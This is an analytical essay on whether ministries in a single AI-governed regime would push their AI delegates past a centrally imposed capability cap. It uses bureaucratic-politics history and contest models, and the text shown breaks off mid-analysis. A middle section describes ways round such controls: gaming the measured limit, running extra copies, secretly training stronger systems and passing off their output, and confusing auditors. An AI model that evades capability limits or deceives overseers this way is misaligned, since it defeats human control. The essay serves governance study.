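# Would rivalry inside a single AI-run regime push its parts to upgrade their AI delegates past agreed limits?

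## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he wrote that such an authority can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else can thwart. Bostrom allowed for an enormous variety of agents within a singleton, each with its own goals, much as in a liberal democracy.

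Suppose such a regime governs through AI systems. The *centre* is the ruler or ruling body, human or AI, that sets limits and hands out resources. The *units* below it are ministries, agencies or court factions, each with its own tasks and resources. Every unit works through a *delegate*, an AI system that acts for it. The centre imposes a *capability cap*, a limit on how capable a delegate may be. An *upgrade* is any change that makes a delegate more capable, whether a new model, extra training, more computing power, better tools or more copies.

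A ruler might keep its AI delegates weaker than they could be because a more able delegate, though it gets more done, is also better placed to deceive the ruler or support a rival. The ruler also has to check its delegates' work, which gets harder as they get cleverer. If a delegate stays well below the ruler's own level, the ruler can still follow its reasoning, notice a false report and shut it down. The drawback is worse administration. A ruler without outside enemies might or might not accept that, but the claim assumes one that does.

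In a simple case, a centre oversees two ministries, Energy and Transport. Each has an AI delegate that plans projects, bids for money and runs operations, and the centre has capped both delegates at the same level. Every year the centre divides one budget between the ministries according to how well each has done. No foreign state could threaten or overtake the regime. The claim is that one ministry will sooner or later get a better delegate than the cap allows, that the other will follow, and that the cap will then do little to limit either delegate.

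### Five links

For that to happen, five things have to be true together:

1. The units have partly rival interests. Energy and Transport both want the regime to survive, but each would rather have the next million itself.
2. The centre rewards relative performance. What Energy gets depends on how it does against Transport, and not only on whether it met a fixed target.
3. A stronger delegate wins more than it costs, where the cost includes the risk of punishment.
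4. A unit can exceed the cap, or get the centre to lift it.
5. None of this needs an external competitor.

An invented example shows how the links work together. Suppose the Energy and Transport ministries share a budget of 100, which equally capable delegates split 50–50. If Energy spends 4 on an upgrade that lifts its share to 60, it is 6 better off. Transport, left with 40, can spend 4 on the same upgrade to get its share back to 50. Both ministries then have 46 instead of 50, but neither would drop its upgrade alone, because it would save 4 and lose 10. If the upgrade cost 12, Energy would be 2 worse off even before Transport responded, so it would have no reason to start.

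The process stops if any one link fails. If the two ministries and their delegates wanted exactly the same things, they would have nothing to compete for. Some people expect this of copies of one AI system, and others dispute it. If the centre paid each ministry a fixed budget, a better delegate would bring Energy no extra money. If the centre controlled every chip and could see what ran on it, a ministry could not upgrade its delegate just because it wanted to.

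The claim needs all five links to hold, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives every link an 80% chance, granting the links before it, should give the whole chain about 33%. At 90% per link, the figure is 59%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. However, a breach becomes more likely the longer the regime lasts. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed, if surveillance and similar technologies let it head off internal challenges. In a regime that lasts that long, even a rare event has many chances to happen. Suppose the incentives stay in place and a first breach has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of a breach within a century is then about 63%.

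The absence of external competitors could undermine another of the conditions, that the centre rewards performance, because a centre may do so only while it has enemies. The economist Bryan Caplan made roughly this point about a global totalitarian state. It could stagnate economically and scientifically without falling behind anybody, and stagnation might even make it more stable, since "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. A centre with that attitude has little reason to give Energy more money for running a better grid.

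The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) that as the threat of outside competition weakens, large-scale politics becomes freer to turn to internal conflict and to rent seeking, which means effort spent on getting a bigger share of existing wealth instead of producing more. Governing units also become freer to entrench themselves. Hanson lists this as one of several known costs of global governance and does not test it. If he is right, the ministries would keep competing after foreign rivalry ended, but in different ways. The energy ministry would gain less from a delegate that runs power stations well and more from one that writes persuasive petitions, finds allies at court and makes the statistics look good, so it would still have a reason to upgrade. A centre may also have its own reasons for wanting its subordinates to compete. *Dangers of Competent Governance*,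 another essay on Hanson's blog, notes in passing that governments often use internal competition at smaller scales.

### Three ways past a cap

A ministry that wants a better AI delegate can ask the centre for one. For example, the energy ministry might say that the winter grid has become too complex for its present system and request an exemption for one season. If the centre agrees, the transport ministry has a good case for equal treatment, and the centre ends up raising the cap itself. This route is easy to overlook because nobody breaks a rule, and it may well be the most likely one in a regime where open disobedience is dangerous.

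Energy can also interpret the rule in its own favour, because any cap has to measure something. If the centre limits the computing power used to train a delegate, Energy can leave the training alone, run forty copies instead of one, and claim, perhaps sincerely, that it has complied. A ministry has more room to do this when there is a wider gap between what the centre measures and what it cares about.

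The remaining way is for Energy to train a stronger system in secret and present its results as the permitted system's work. This requires hardware, accomplices and an inspector who misses it. A monopoly of force does not solve the problem, because a ruler has to find the wrongdoers before it can punish them. A commenter made this point under *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a conversation transcript on a discussion forum, and gave the example of the Soviet Union, whose rulers could not catch every trick used to inflate reported output.

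The centre needs resolve to refuse an agency's request for an upgrade, careful drafting to prevent self-serving readings of the limits, and inspections to find hidden systems, which it cannot detect any other way. So a historical case in which an agency cheated in secret is weak evidence of whether a ruler would have granted the same thing if the agency had asked.

This race differs from one between states, which each fear conquest and have no authority above them that could forbid the race. The two ministries do have such an authority. The race also differs from a coup, because Energy wants a larger share from the centre and has no plan to replace it, although a minister with by far the best delegate in the regime may start to consider doing so. Nor does the claim require a delegate that seeks power for itself. Both delegates may be perfectly obedient, and the race can happen because each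 does what its ministry wants.

### Could a singleton simply forbid it?

One could quickly dismiss the whole question by denying that such a regime is a singleton. Bostrom wrote that all possible singletons can solve global coordination problems, and dangerous arms races come first on his list of such problems. A race between two ministries is a small arms race, so on this view a regime that cannot stop it was never a singleton.

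This is a fair point about words, but it settles less than it seems to. Bostrom's list covers problems that may be unsolvable among many independent agencies *at the top level*, and ministries are below that level. The centre may also be able to stop an upgrade but allow it because it decides that the better grid is worth it. And a centre that can prevent threats to its own supremacy can't necessarily prevent every breach of its rules. An AI transport planner slightly more capable than the rules allow, for example, doesn't threaten that supremacy. The trouble would come from a long series of upgrades, each tolerable when it happened, that together left the centre unable to enforce much of anything. The regime would then no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and the claim would describe one way in which singletons end.

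Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a fuller argument that a single government could hold competition in check. The paper is about an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Its historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming societies got more food from the same land, so they grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than they were. Nobody could have stopped this with stone-age technology.

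Assadi names three conditions that might allow people to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack. Without at least one of them, Assadi thinks, such a future is unavoidable. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but have long-run effects nobody wants. A capability cap is such a ban, since an upgrade helps the ministry that makes it but the centre does not want it. Assadi also thinks advanced AI could help a civilisation keep to its choices, because AI systems need not age or die, and their owners might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

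The argument shows why competition between states need not continue under a world government. But it treats that government as one actor, in which choice "by leaders" replaces competitive pressure. Assadi does not ask what happens when the leaders' own ministries stand to gain from the banned practice. Assadi does say in a note that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but would not guarantee it, and discusses how such a government might dissolve into competing successor states, turn tyrannical or decay for lack of competition. None of these cases involves a government that stays whole while its parts compete. Assadi comes closest to that case in a footnote on whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, under the Articles of Confederation. Assadi leaves the question open, but the example suggests that being "one actor" can be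 a matter of degree.

Assadi also sets aside competition that somebody has set up on purpose, such as businesses competing for customers or politicians for votes, because it can be part of a future that people have chosen. The two ministries are hard to classify under this rule, because the centre deliberately set up their yearly contest for the budget but had forbidden the contest in upgrades that grew out of it.

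### A thin literature

Very little writing addresses this exact question. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) suggests a reason. Most discussion of advanced AI has, at least until recently, assumed that one system ends up in complete control, so all that matters is whether its goals are good. Under that assumption, the regime has no separate ministries that could compete with each other.

Most writing on AI and government is about relationships other than rivalry between the parts of a single regime. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how AI might tip the balance between the state and its citizens' liberty towards despotism or towards a state too weak to govern. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that describes itself as closer to work in progress, considers how the first project to build human-level AI might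 become a de facto world government, and who should control it.

One detail in the Forethought note comes close. It recommends fixing each member country's voting power in advance. If votes followed population, a country could multiply its digital or biological citizens, and whichever country grew fastest could seize power. Here the members of a single regime compete by making more minds because the allocation rule rewards it, and no outsider is involved. Fixing the votes in advance would remove that incentive. The point is one item in a list of design suggestions, and Forethought does not develop it into a theory of internal competition.

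Most direct argument about whether a world government's parts would turn on each other is informal. In the forum exchange about world government, one participant argued that if the United States were completely cut off from the world, its states would have less reason to take part in the federal government and more reason to grab what they could. Another thought the forces holding the country together had always been internal. A third expected a single ruling AI to watch itself for early signs of such competition and eliminate them. None of them offered evidence beyond the example of the United States, and it is hard to see what direct evidence they could have offered, since no such regime has ever existed.

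That leaves analogies with human ministries and armed services, imperial courts, mathematical models of contests, and experiments with present-day AI agents. Human cases can show that this kind of incentive exists and that people have acted on it. They are a weaker guide to software, because its owner can copy, inspect and reset it in ways that no ruler could apply to a minister. Bostrom warned against a related mistake, assuming that a singleton must have the familiar traits of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers. He wrote that some singletons would have these traits and others might not.

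## Why would parts of one regime compete with each other?

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that government policy comes from a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors rather than from one mind weighing the country's interests. He and others, including Morton Halperin in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), developed the bureaucratic-politics view. On this view, offices bargain with each other over policy and can end up with an outcome that none of them wanted.

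The parts of a regime bargain because each sees the world from its own tasks, even if nobody is greedy. The usual slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit". During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force had no plan for destroying only the missile sites, but it did have one for bombing Cuba as part of an invasion. So it talked about some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known sites. By the time anyone cleared up the confusion, a strong group of advisers had formed behind the blockade. An energy ministry could mislead its ruler just as innocently. Its staff think about blackouts all day, so they would report that a better AI delegate for the grid is the regime's most urgent need, and the transport ministry would report the same about the railways.

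The economist Anthony Downs thought officials had mixed motives, including loyalty, pride in good work, laziness and the wish for territory, meaning an area in which their office makes its own decisions. *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (Conybeare 1984) recounts that he expected the mixture to change as an agency ages, with "climbers", who see growth as good for their careers, dominating in the early years. If he was right, rivalry within a new regime full of new ministries would be strongest at the start.

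### Could the ruler just overrule them?

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that the bureaucratic-politics view gave presidents an excuse for their own failures. A president chooses most of the important players, decides who gets to talk to him, and can dismiss people or move tasks and money between offices. Officials' positions also predicted their opinions rather badly in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the uniformed military wanted to use force but the Secretary of Defense at first called for diplomacy. Allison had emphasized a ten-day delay before a spy plane flew over western Cuba, which he blamed on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly it. Krasner attributed only five of those days to the quarrel and the other five to an engine failure and bad weather. He concluded that offices make policy on their own only where the president isn't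 paying attention.

Two decades later, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, asked why a president would bargain at all with people he has appointed and can sack. They suggested that he might have to if his subordinates have supporters outside the executive, above all in Congress, or know things that he does not. They also thought that Allison had put so many factors into his account that nobody could tell which ones mattered.

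These criticisms apply even more strongly to a singleton than to the United States. There may be no Congress for the energy minister to complain to, and the centre can replace a delegate more easily than Kennedy could replace an admiral. The minister could still exploit the centre's lack of knowledge or attention. The energy ministry will know more about its grid than the centre does, unless the centre works hard to find out. Bendor and Hammond cite Kohl's 1975 test of several models of how presidents and subordinates work together, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view about it. A human ruler of the whole world would have very little attention to spare for any one ministry, though an AI ruler might have plenty.

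Krasner conceded that Allison was much more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they reach them. Kennedy gave the Cuban missile crisis virtually all his time and personally ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500, yet the Navy seems not to have done so promptly. It was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while the president and his advisers did not know of any contact with Soviet vessels. Keeping a capability cap in force is almost entirely a matter of carrying out a decision. The centre might write the rule in an afternoon, but would then have to make ministries follow it for decades, including many years when the cap was nobody's main concern.

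The centre would not end the rivalry by merging the rivals. The political scientist Warner Schilling, whose analysis Bendor and Hammond draw on, considered plans to regroup the American armed forces by function. Such a plan would have moved some arguments between the Air Force and the Navy inside a single command, and turned some arguments within the Air Force into arguments between commands. A merged Ministry of Energy and Transport would likewise have a grid division and a railway division, each with its own work and priorities. The two divisions would still disagree, though the merger could change who wins because different people would settle the dispute.

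Bendor and Hammond distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs, and a ruler has less reason to worry about the second kind. Two offices that want the same thing can disagree bitterly about how to get it, but they have good reason to try persuading each other before they bargain or use tricks. So an argument between Energy and Transport doesn't prove that they have the rival interests the claim depends on.

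### Niskanen's bureau

The best-known account of offices that want more money is the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest possible budget, as long as it covers the cost of the output the bureau has promised its sponsor. The *sponsor* is whoever pays, which is a legislature in Niskanen's account and the centre in a singleton.

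Suppose the sponsor values Q units of the bureau's output at 100Q − Q², and each unit costs 60 to produce. An extra unit is worth roughly 100 − 2Q to the sponsor, so its value falls as Q rises. The sponsor should buy until an extra unit is worth what it costs, so 100 − 2Q = 60 and Q = 20. Those 20 units are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves the sponsor 400 better off.

The bureau would like to make much more. The most the sponsor would pay for Q units is their full value, 100Q − Q², which grows until Q reaches 50. But the bureau also has to cover its costs of 60Q, and setting 100Q − Q² equal to 60Q gives Q = 40. The bureau therefore produces 40 units on a budget of 2,400, twice the efficient output and budget. The sponsor gains nothing, because it pays the units' full value. The last unit is worth about 20 to the sponsor but costs 60.

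The sponsor accepts this because it has nobody else to buy from and doesn't know what a unit costs. If it knew, it could order 20 units for 1,200. Instead, the bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 40 units for 2,400, and the sponsor can't find out that half as much was available for half the price. Conybeare shows that a bureau without the bargaining power to make the sponsor pay the full value of its whole output may produce less than a private industry would.

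Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied a similar kind of power in a model where a bureau puts its spending proposal directly to voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. The bureau can win the most spending when this fallback is lower than the typical voter wants, because voters will then prefer a bloated budget to the fallback. A ministry asking the centre for an exemption from the cap could use the same method by leaving out any plan in which the old delegate manages well enough with more engineers.

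A centre with AI auditors might know its ministries' costs much better than any legislature does. Niskanen's result would then weaken or disappear, at least until the ministries had delegates good enough to confuse the auditors.

### Do officials really want bigger budgets?

The evidence for Niskanen's assumption is mixed at best. His model has a testable implication, which is that a bureau that maximises its budget should never be able to get more money by producing less. In the example, the sponsor pays an average of 100 − Q per unit, so a bureau that makes 40 units gets 60 for each. Making fewer would raise the payment per unit but shrink the total budget. Economists express this as an elasticity, which should be one or higher (in the example it is 1.5). Conybeare reports a survey by McGuire of three studies that gave 19 such elasticities. Only six were greater than one, so, taken at face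 value, most of these bureaus could have had larger budgets by producing less.

McGuire's explanation was that most of the studies looked at local governments, where the sponsors who pay for services know more and interfere more. Conybeare objected that sponsors with that much control should push output down towards the efficient level, whereas these bureaus produced even more than the amount that would maximise their budgets. André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected further appraisals in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). Officials tend to ask for more money, but it is less clear that they get it, or that a growing budget does much for their own pay and careers.

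The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy explained why senior officials might not fight for larger budgets. An official who does so makes the effort personally but shares the benefit with the whole bureau. Dunleavy thought senior officials would instead try to shape the bureau to suit themselves. They would rather work on interesting problems in a small, elite office close to political power than run a huge organisation with many staff and many things that can go wrong. So they may be happy to hand routine work to separate agencies or contractors, even if much of the budget goes with it.

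James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies care more about autonomy than size. An agency with a clear task and no rivals may turn down money if an awkward new duty comes with it. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI, for example, spent years keeping out of drug enforcement.

None of this removes the motive for upgrades, and Dunleavy's version may strengthen it. An official who wants a small, brilliant office near the ruler would have more use for a very capable delegate than for another ten thousand clerks. Wilson's version could strengthen or weaken the motive. Energy might want a delegate that lets it stop relying on Transport's data, but it might also refuse an upgrade that came with inspectors from the centre.

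### Competition as the cure

Niskanen's model is awkward support for the claim, because his own remedy for oversupply was competition between bureaus. Suppose two bureaus can do the same job at 60 per unit. One offers 40 units for 2,400, which is all they are worth to the sponsor. The other offers 30 units for 1,800. Those are worth 2,100, so the sponsor would gain 300 and should accept. The first bureau can then offer 20 units for 1,200, which leaves the sponsor a gain of 400, and no offer that covers a bureau's costs can beat that. Rivalry has reduced output to the efficient level, and the sponsor didn't need to know the bureaus' costs.

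Later work mostly agrees that competition restrains bureaus. Conybeare finds that when a bureau would otherwise produce too much, competition moves its output closer to the competitive level. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe suggested in 1982 that competition among officials inside a bureau might remove their incentive to maximise its budget. Niskanen found that some merged bureaus got larger budgets than they would have had separately, as one would expect if monopoly is the problem, though Conybeare thought there were better tests. A centre aware of this work might deliberately make its ministries compete, and it could get a leaner government by doing so.

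But a leaner government may still break its caps. Suppose a forbidden upgrade would cut the two bureaus' cost per unit from 60 to 50. A bureau with no rival could then produce 50 units instead of 40, and its budget would rise from 2,400 to 2,500, a gain of about 4% that is hardly worth a serious risk of punishment. A bureau with a rival could use the upgrade to win the whole job, by offering the sponsor 20 units for 1,100. The rival, still paying 60 a unit, couldn't match that without making a loss. So the competition that cures oversupply can also make a better delegate far more valuable. How far each side would go depends on prizes and costs, which contest models cover more carefully.

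Ministries also may not compete in Niskanen's sense. His remedy needs two offices that offer the same service, while Energy and Transport offer different ones. Each is the only supplier of its service, so it can make the centre a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the two are rivals only because they draw on the same budget. This arrangement could combine the drawbacks of monopoly and rivalry, since neither ministry pushes the other to keep its costs down, but each still loses when the other does well.

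### Working for a ruler's favour

Offices can compete for a sponsor's money, but in a dictatorship they may also compete for the ruler's approval. The most closely studied case is Nazi Germany. In *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited*, Breton and Wintrobe (1986) applied their theory of bureaucracy to the officials who organised the Holocaust. According to the summary in *The bureaucracy of murder* (2004), an article that adds evidence for their argument, superiors got what they wanted by letting parts of the bureaucracy compete, and over time they traded "informal payments" for "informal services". An informal service is something useful that no order or job description requires, and the payment might be promotion, resources or new powers. So these subordinates looked for ways to be useful instead of passively following rigid orders, and many of them were inventive about it.

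Vague orders leave room for this kind of initiative, and Hitler gave a lot of them. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) describes his directives on government as sporadic, usually spoken and often "delphic". By early 1938 the ministers had stopped meeting as a cabinet. That October Hans Lammers, the only link between Hitler and the ministries, wrote to beg for an audience because urgent matters had piled up since his last detailed report in early September. Personal loyalty to Hitler counted for more than the office a man held. Kershaw thinks this disorder came from Hitler's dislike of paperwork and his need to keep his image clear of infighting and unpopular policies, not from a deliberate plan.

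Kershaw took his title from a 1934 speech by an official named Werner Willikens. Willikens told his audience that anyone who worked towards the Führer, along his lines and towards his aims, would one day have the "finest reward" of seeing his work suddenly become law. The London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox* quotes Kershaw as saying that Hitler's personal style of rule encouraged radical proposals from below, and that Hitler backed those that fitted his broad goals. People who made such proposals helped drive a radicalisation that nobody could stop.

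Competition between offices can produce an outcome that the ruler never asked for and no official wanted. The ruler announces a goal but no method. Several offices guess at what he would like, and the bolder guess is usually safer, because an official who does too little looks lukewarm while one who does too much looks keen. The ruler then approves one of the schemes, often after it has started. Everyone else can now see what earns approval, so the next round of proposals goes further. This escalation only requires each official to avoid looking less committed than the others.

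This would fit the claim well, since an eager ministry might make an unauthorised upgrade and hope to have it approved later. But the agencies did not always compete by guessing the ruler's wishes. Volckart (2003), in *Bureau Competition and Economic Policies in Nazi Germany, 1933-39*, tested Wintrobe's theory on four economic policy agencies: the ministries of economic affairs and employment, the German Labour Front, which had replaced the trade unions, and the Reich Sustenance Corporation, which controlled farmers and food retailers. If the theory was right, their programmes should have moved steadily closer to what Hitler wanted.

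Parts of the Nazi regime competed with each other. In August 1934 a grocers' association in Chemnitz told its members that two powers in Berlin were fighting over them and that nobody knew where grocers belonged. At one meeting a leading official of the Sustenance Corporation threatened representatives of a rival association with the concentration camp. Money was at stake as well as jurisdiction. By 1938 the corporation had between 20,000 and 30,000 functionaries and spent more than 70 million marks a year on its own upkeep.

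The theory implies that the agencies should have adapted their programmes, but they didn't. In 1936 Hitler set up an office under Hermann Göring to make Germany economically self-sufficient, and the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, lost most of his power. Schacht never tried to win it back with an even more radical plan. Volckart found that agencies instead put their effort into seizing powers from each other without permission, hoping Hitler would confirm the seizure later. He often did, and he tended to back whoever had been most ruthless. He also let the losers keep their titles and incomes, so they had little reason to study his wishes and try again. Wintrobe thought loyalty held these bargains together, but it turned out to be unnecessary to the explanation, because the agencies had nobody else to offer their support to.

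Units therefore seem likely to compete in whatever way the ruler rewards. If the centre punishes every unauthorised upgrade and takes back what the ministry gained from it, Energy and Transport will compete through petitions, statistics or better engineering instead. If the centre tends to forgive upgrades that worked, ministries will notice and start exceeding the cap first and asking permission afterwards. Treating losers generously should also slow the race, because a ministry that loses little by coming second has less reason to cheat.

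The German evidence has limits. The regime had foreign rivals and was preparing for war, so it can't show how ministries behave when a government has no enemies. But its agencies also fought over which office should register grocers, which seems to have had nothing to do with foreign rivals. Hitler was also an unusual dictator. Kershaw contrasts him with Stalin, who sent a stream of letters and directives, chaired all the important committees and tried to centralise decisions. Kershaw sees no comparable runaway radicalisation in the Soviet Union, despite its brutality, so one-man rule does not have to produce this pattern.

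A capability cap would also be much more exact than anything Hitler told his ministers, which should leave less room for eager guesses about what the centre wants. But ministries would receive other orders too. If the centre demands no blackouts this winter, and the permitted delegate can't guarantee that, the energy minister has to guess whether the centre would punish a blackout or a breach of the cap more severely. A centre that dealt with its ministries as closely as Stalin did could tell him, but one that ruled as Hitler did would leave him to work it out, and the transport minister would face the same choice.

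## When does competition turn into a race to upgrade delegates?

Whether a minister breaks the cap depends partly on what he stands to gain. Economists study such choices with models of *contests*, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance or share of a prize and nobody gets the spending back. Energy and Transport are in a contest whenever both pay for better petitions, statistics or AI delegates to win more of the same budget. Economists can use these models to work out which prizes, costs and punishments would make a breach worthwhile, though the models can't show that a real ministry would commit one.

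The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the rivals' total spending. If Energy spends 30 and Transport spends 10, Energy has a 75% chance of winning. Ministries that don't mind risk value these odds of winning the whole prize the same as a 75–25 split by the centre.

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize V. If Energy spends x and the others together spend Y, Energy's expected net gain is V·x/(x + Y) − x. Spending one more unit raises its expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)², so it should keep spending until that falls to 1. The rivals are equal, so they all end up spending the same amount, and Y = (n − 1)x. Each therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², for a total of (n − 1)V/n. Going from two rivals to ten cuts each rival's spending from V/4 to 0.09V but raises the total from V/2 to 0.9V.

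With a budget of 90, Energy and Transport would each spend 22.5 and have 22.5 left. If neither spent anything, each would have 45, but that is hard to sustain because either ministry could then win the whole budget by spending a tiny amount.

Rivals in this model waste the same proportion of a prize whether it is small or large, as *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out, so a regime that doubles the contested budget should expect twice the waste. The proportion rises if spending has a stronger effect on the odds of winning. If a ministry that outspends its rival two to one has odds of four to one instead of two to one, two rivals use up the entire prize, according to a result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). The proportion falls if each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If the cost rises with the square of effort, two rivals waste a quarter of the prize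 instead of half, according to a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026).

A centre that measures results very precisely could therefore make the contest fiercer, because a slightly better delegate would reliably show up in its figures. Spreading the decision over several rounds helps a little. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals never use up the full prize when a finite number of battles can decide the contest, although the upper limit on waste approaches the full prize as the minimum number of battles needed to decide it increases.

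### People spend more than they should

People usually spend more than the Tullock model predicts. Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test in 1989, putting people in changing pairs to compete for $8. The model predicted that each person would spend $2, but the average was significantly higher, and individuals differed a lot. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such experiments. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than predicted, by 10% to 256%. The median excess was 72%, and in some experiments the average participant lost money.

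The excess was smaller in contests between two people. Sheremeta's regression implies an excess of about 22% when two players each start with as much money as the prize is worth and meet a new opponent every round. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) re-examines the same 30 experiments and also reports that the excess grows with the number of contestants. A regime with a dozen ministries might therefore waste much more than a two-ministry example suggests.

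One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, with predicted spending of 22.5 each. People with 60 to spend used 29.3 on average, while people with 40 used 21.0. This is roughly what we would expect if some people picked numbers almost at random, because random choices are higher on average when the allowed range is wider.

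People also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it, and those who paid more for it also tended to pay more for real prizes. In an experiment by Mago and colleagues, 67% of participants behaved as if they cared about earning more than others in their group. People may also misjudge probabilities, and *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) adds impulsiveness as a possible cause.

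A ministry with a capable AI delegate should make fewer arithmetical mistakes than a student in a laboratory. But a minister who enjoys beating his colleagues will still enjoy it with an AI delegate, and he probably decides whether to buy the upgrade. Ministries are also organisations, and groups competing with groups overspend even more than individuals do.

Some of the conditions that reduced overspending could exist in a government. People spent closer to the predicted amount when they received a share of the prize proportional to their spending instead of a chance to win all of it. When rivals could talk to each other, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. But spending didn't break any rules, so the experiments are better evidence about how hard people compete than about whether they disobey.

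### A forbidden upgrade

In Tullock's model a rival can spend any amount, but a ministry under a capability cap either keeps to the cap or breaks it. Suppose the centre divides a budget of 90 between Energy and Transport in proportion to their delegates' capability, and caps each delegate at 1. A forbidden upgrade costs 5 and raises a delegate's capability to 2.

If both comply, each gets 45. If only Energy upgrades, it has two thirds of the total capability and gets 60, which leaves 55 after paying for the upgrade. Transport gets 30. If both upgrade, they split the budget evenly again, and each has 40 left after paying for the upgrade. The table gives Energy's result first.

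| | Transport complies | Transport upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Energy complies** | 45, 45 | 30, 55 |
| **Energy upgrades** | 55, 30 | 40, 40 |

As in the earlier example with a budget of 100, each ministry is better off upgrading whatever the other does, though here it gains 10 by doing so. So both upgrade, and both end up 5 worse off than if they had complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. It can happen without an external competitor. Both ministers could sincerely vote for the cap, since each is better off by 5 if both comply, and still break it afterward.

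The race can continue past a capability of 2. Only relative capability matters, so a ministry that goes from 2 to 4 while its rival stays at 2 also raises its share from 45 to 60. Every doubling is worth 15 before costs, and the ministries will keep upgrading until a doubling costs more than that. A cap that held easily when a doubling cost 20 could fail a few years later if the price fell below 15, even if no ministry had become more ambitious.

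Punishment can stop the race if it is severe and likely enough. If the centre fines an upgraded ministry 45 but lets it keep the budget it won, and upgrading gains the ministry 10, the fine deters only if the chance of detection is above 10/45, or 2 in 9. With a fine of 20, the chance would have to exceed one half, and a fine below 10 would not deter even if detection were certain. If the centre kept the fine at 45 and also restored the even budget split whenever it caught a lone upgrader, a chance above 1 in 6 would be enough.

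However, a fine of 45 equals a compliant ministry's whole budget. Taking that much from Energy might cause blackouts for which the centre itself would be responsible. The centre could punish the minister personally instead of fining the ministry, but then the minister's own gain from the upgrade matters as well as the ministry's.

The game also leaves out the danger that more capable delegates pose to the centre, since neither ministry's 40 includes it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar problem among firms, which can profit from using AI systems that nobody has properly checked while everyone shares the risk. No single owner in a market bears the whole loss, but a regime's centre does, so it has every reason to charge the ministries for the danger if it knows what they are running.

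In the game, better delegates only change how the same 90 is divided. Real upgrades might also improve the grid or the railways, which would make the race less wasteful than it is in the game.

### Changing the budget rule

A fixed budget of 45 for each ministry would remove the race, but it would also remove the reward for good work.

The centre doesn't have to go that far. In the example, an upgrade costs 5 and wins a ministry another sixth of the contested money, so it is only worth buying if the contested money exceeds 30. The centre could guarantee each ministry 31 and divide only the remaining 28 by performance. It would still reward performance, but a lone upgrade would bring in about 4.7, less than its cost. If the price of an upgrade later fell to 2, the centre would have to cut the contested part below 12. It would need to keep revising the rule as AI got cheaper, and the ministries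 would have little reason to tell it that the price had fallen.

The centre could instead reward each ministry against a fixed target, so that Energy's success doesn't reduce Transport's reward. Ministries would then not have to fear falling behind, but they may still be tempted to upgrade. If the centre gives Energy a reward of 10 for a winter without blackouts, and only the forbidden delegate can deliver one, Energy still gains 5 by upgrading, whether or not it has a rival.

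A centre may also have good reason to want a contest. Letina, Liu and Netzer consider an employer who relies on a reviewer to judge people's work but suspects the reviewer is too lenient. If the employer promised a bonus for good work, the reviewer could call everybody's work good. The employer does best to fix the prizes in advance and let people compete for them, since a lenient reviewer then can't create extra rewards. A centre that doubts its auditors might set a fixed budget for the same reason, and one ministry's gain would then be another's loss.

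### When the same ministries meet every year

Even with the tempting budget rule, the two ministries might restrain each other. Suppose they face the same choice every year, the upgrade costs 5 a year to run, and each can see what the other did last year. Suppose also that both comply until one upgrades, after which both upgrade permanently. A ministry that upgrades first gains 10 that year and then loses 5 in every later year, because it gets 40 instead of 45.

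Whether the breach is worthwhile depends on the *discount factor* δ, the value today of one unit of next year's money. The later losses are worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 10 when δ is at least 2/3. A minister who values 100 next year at 67 or more today should therefore hold back.

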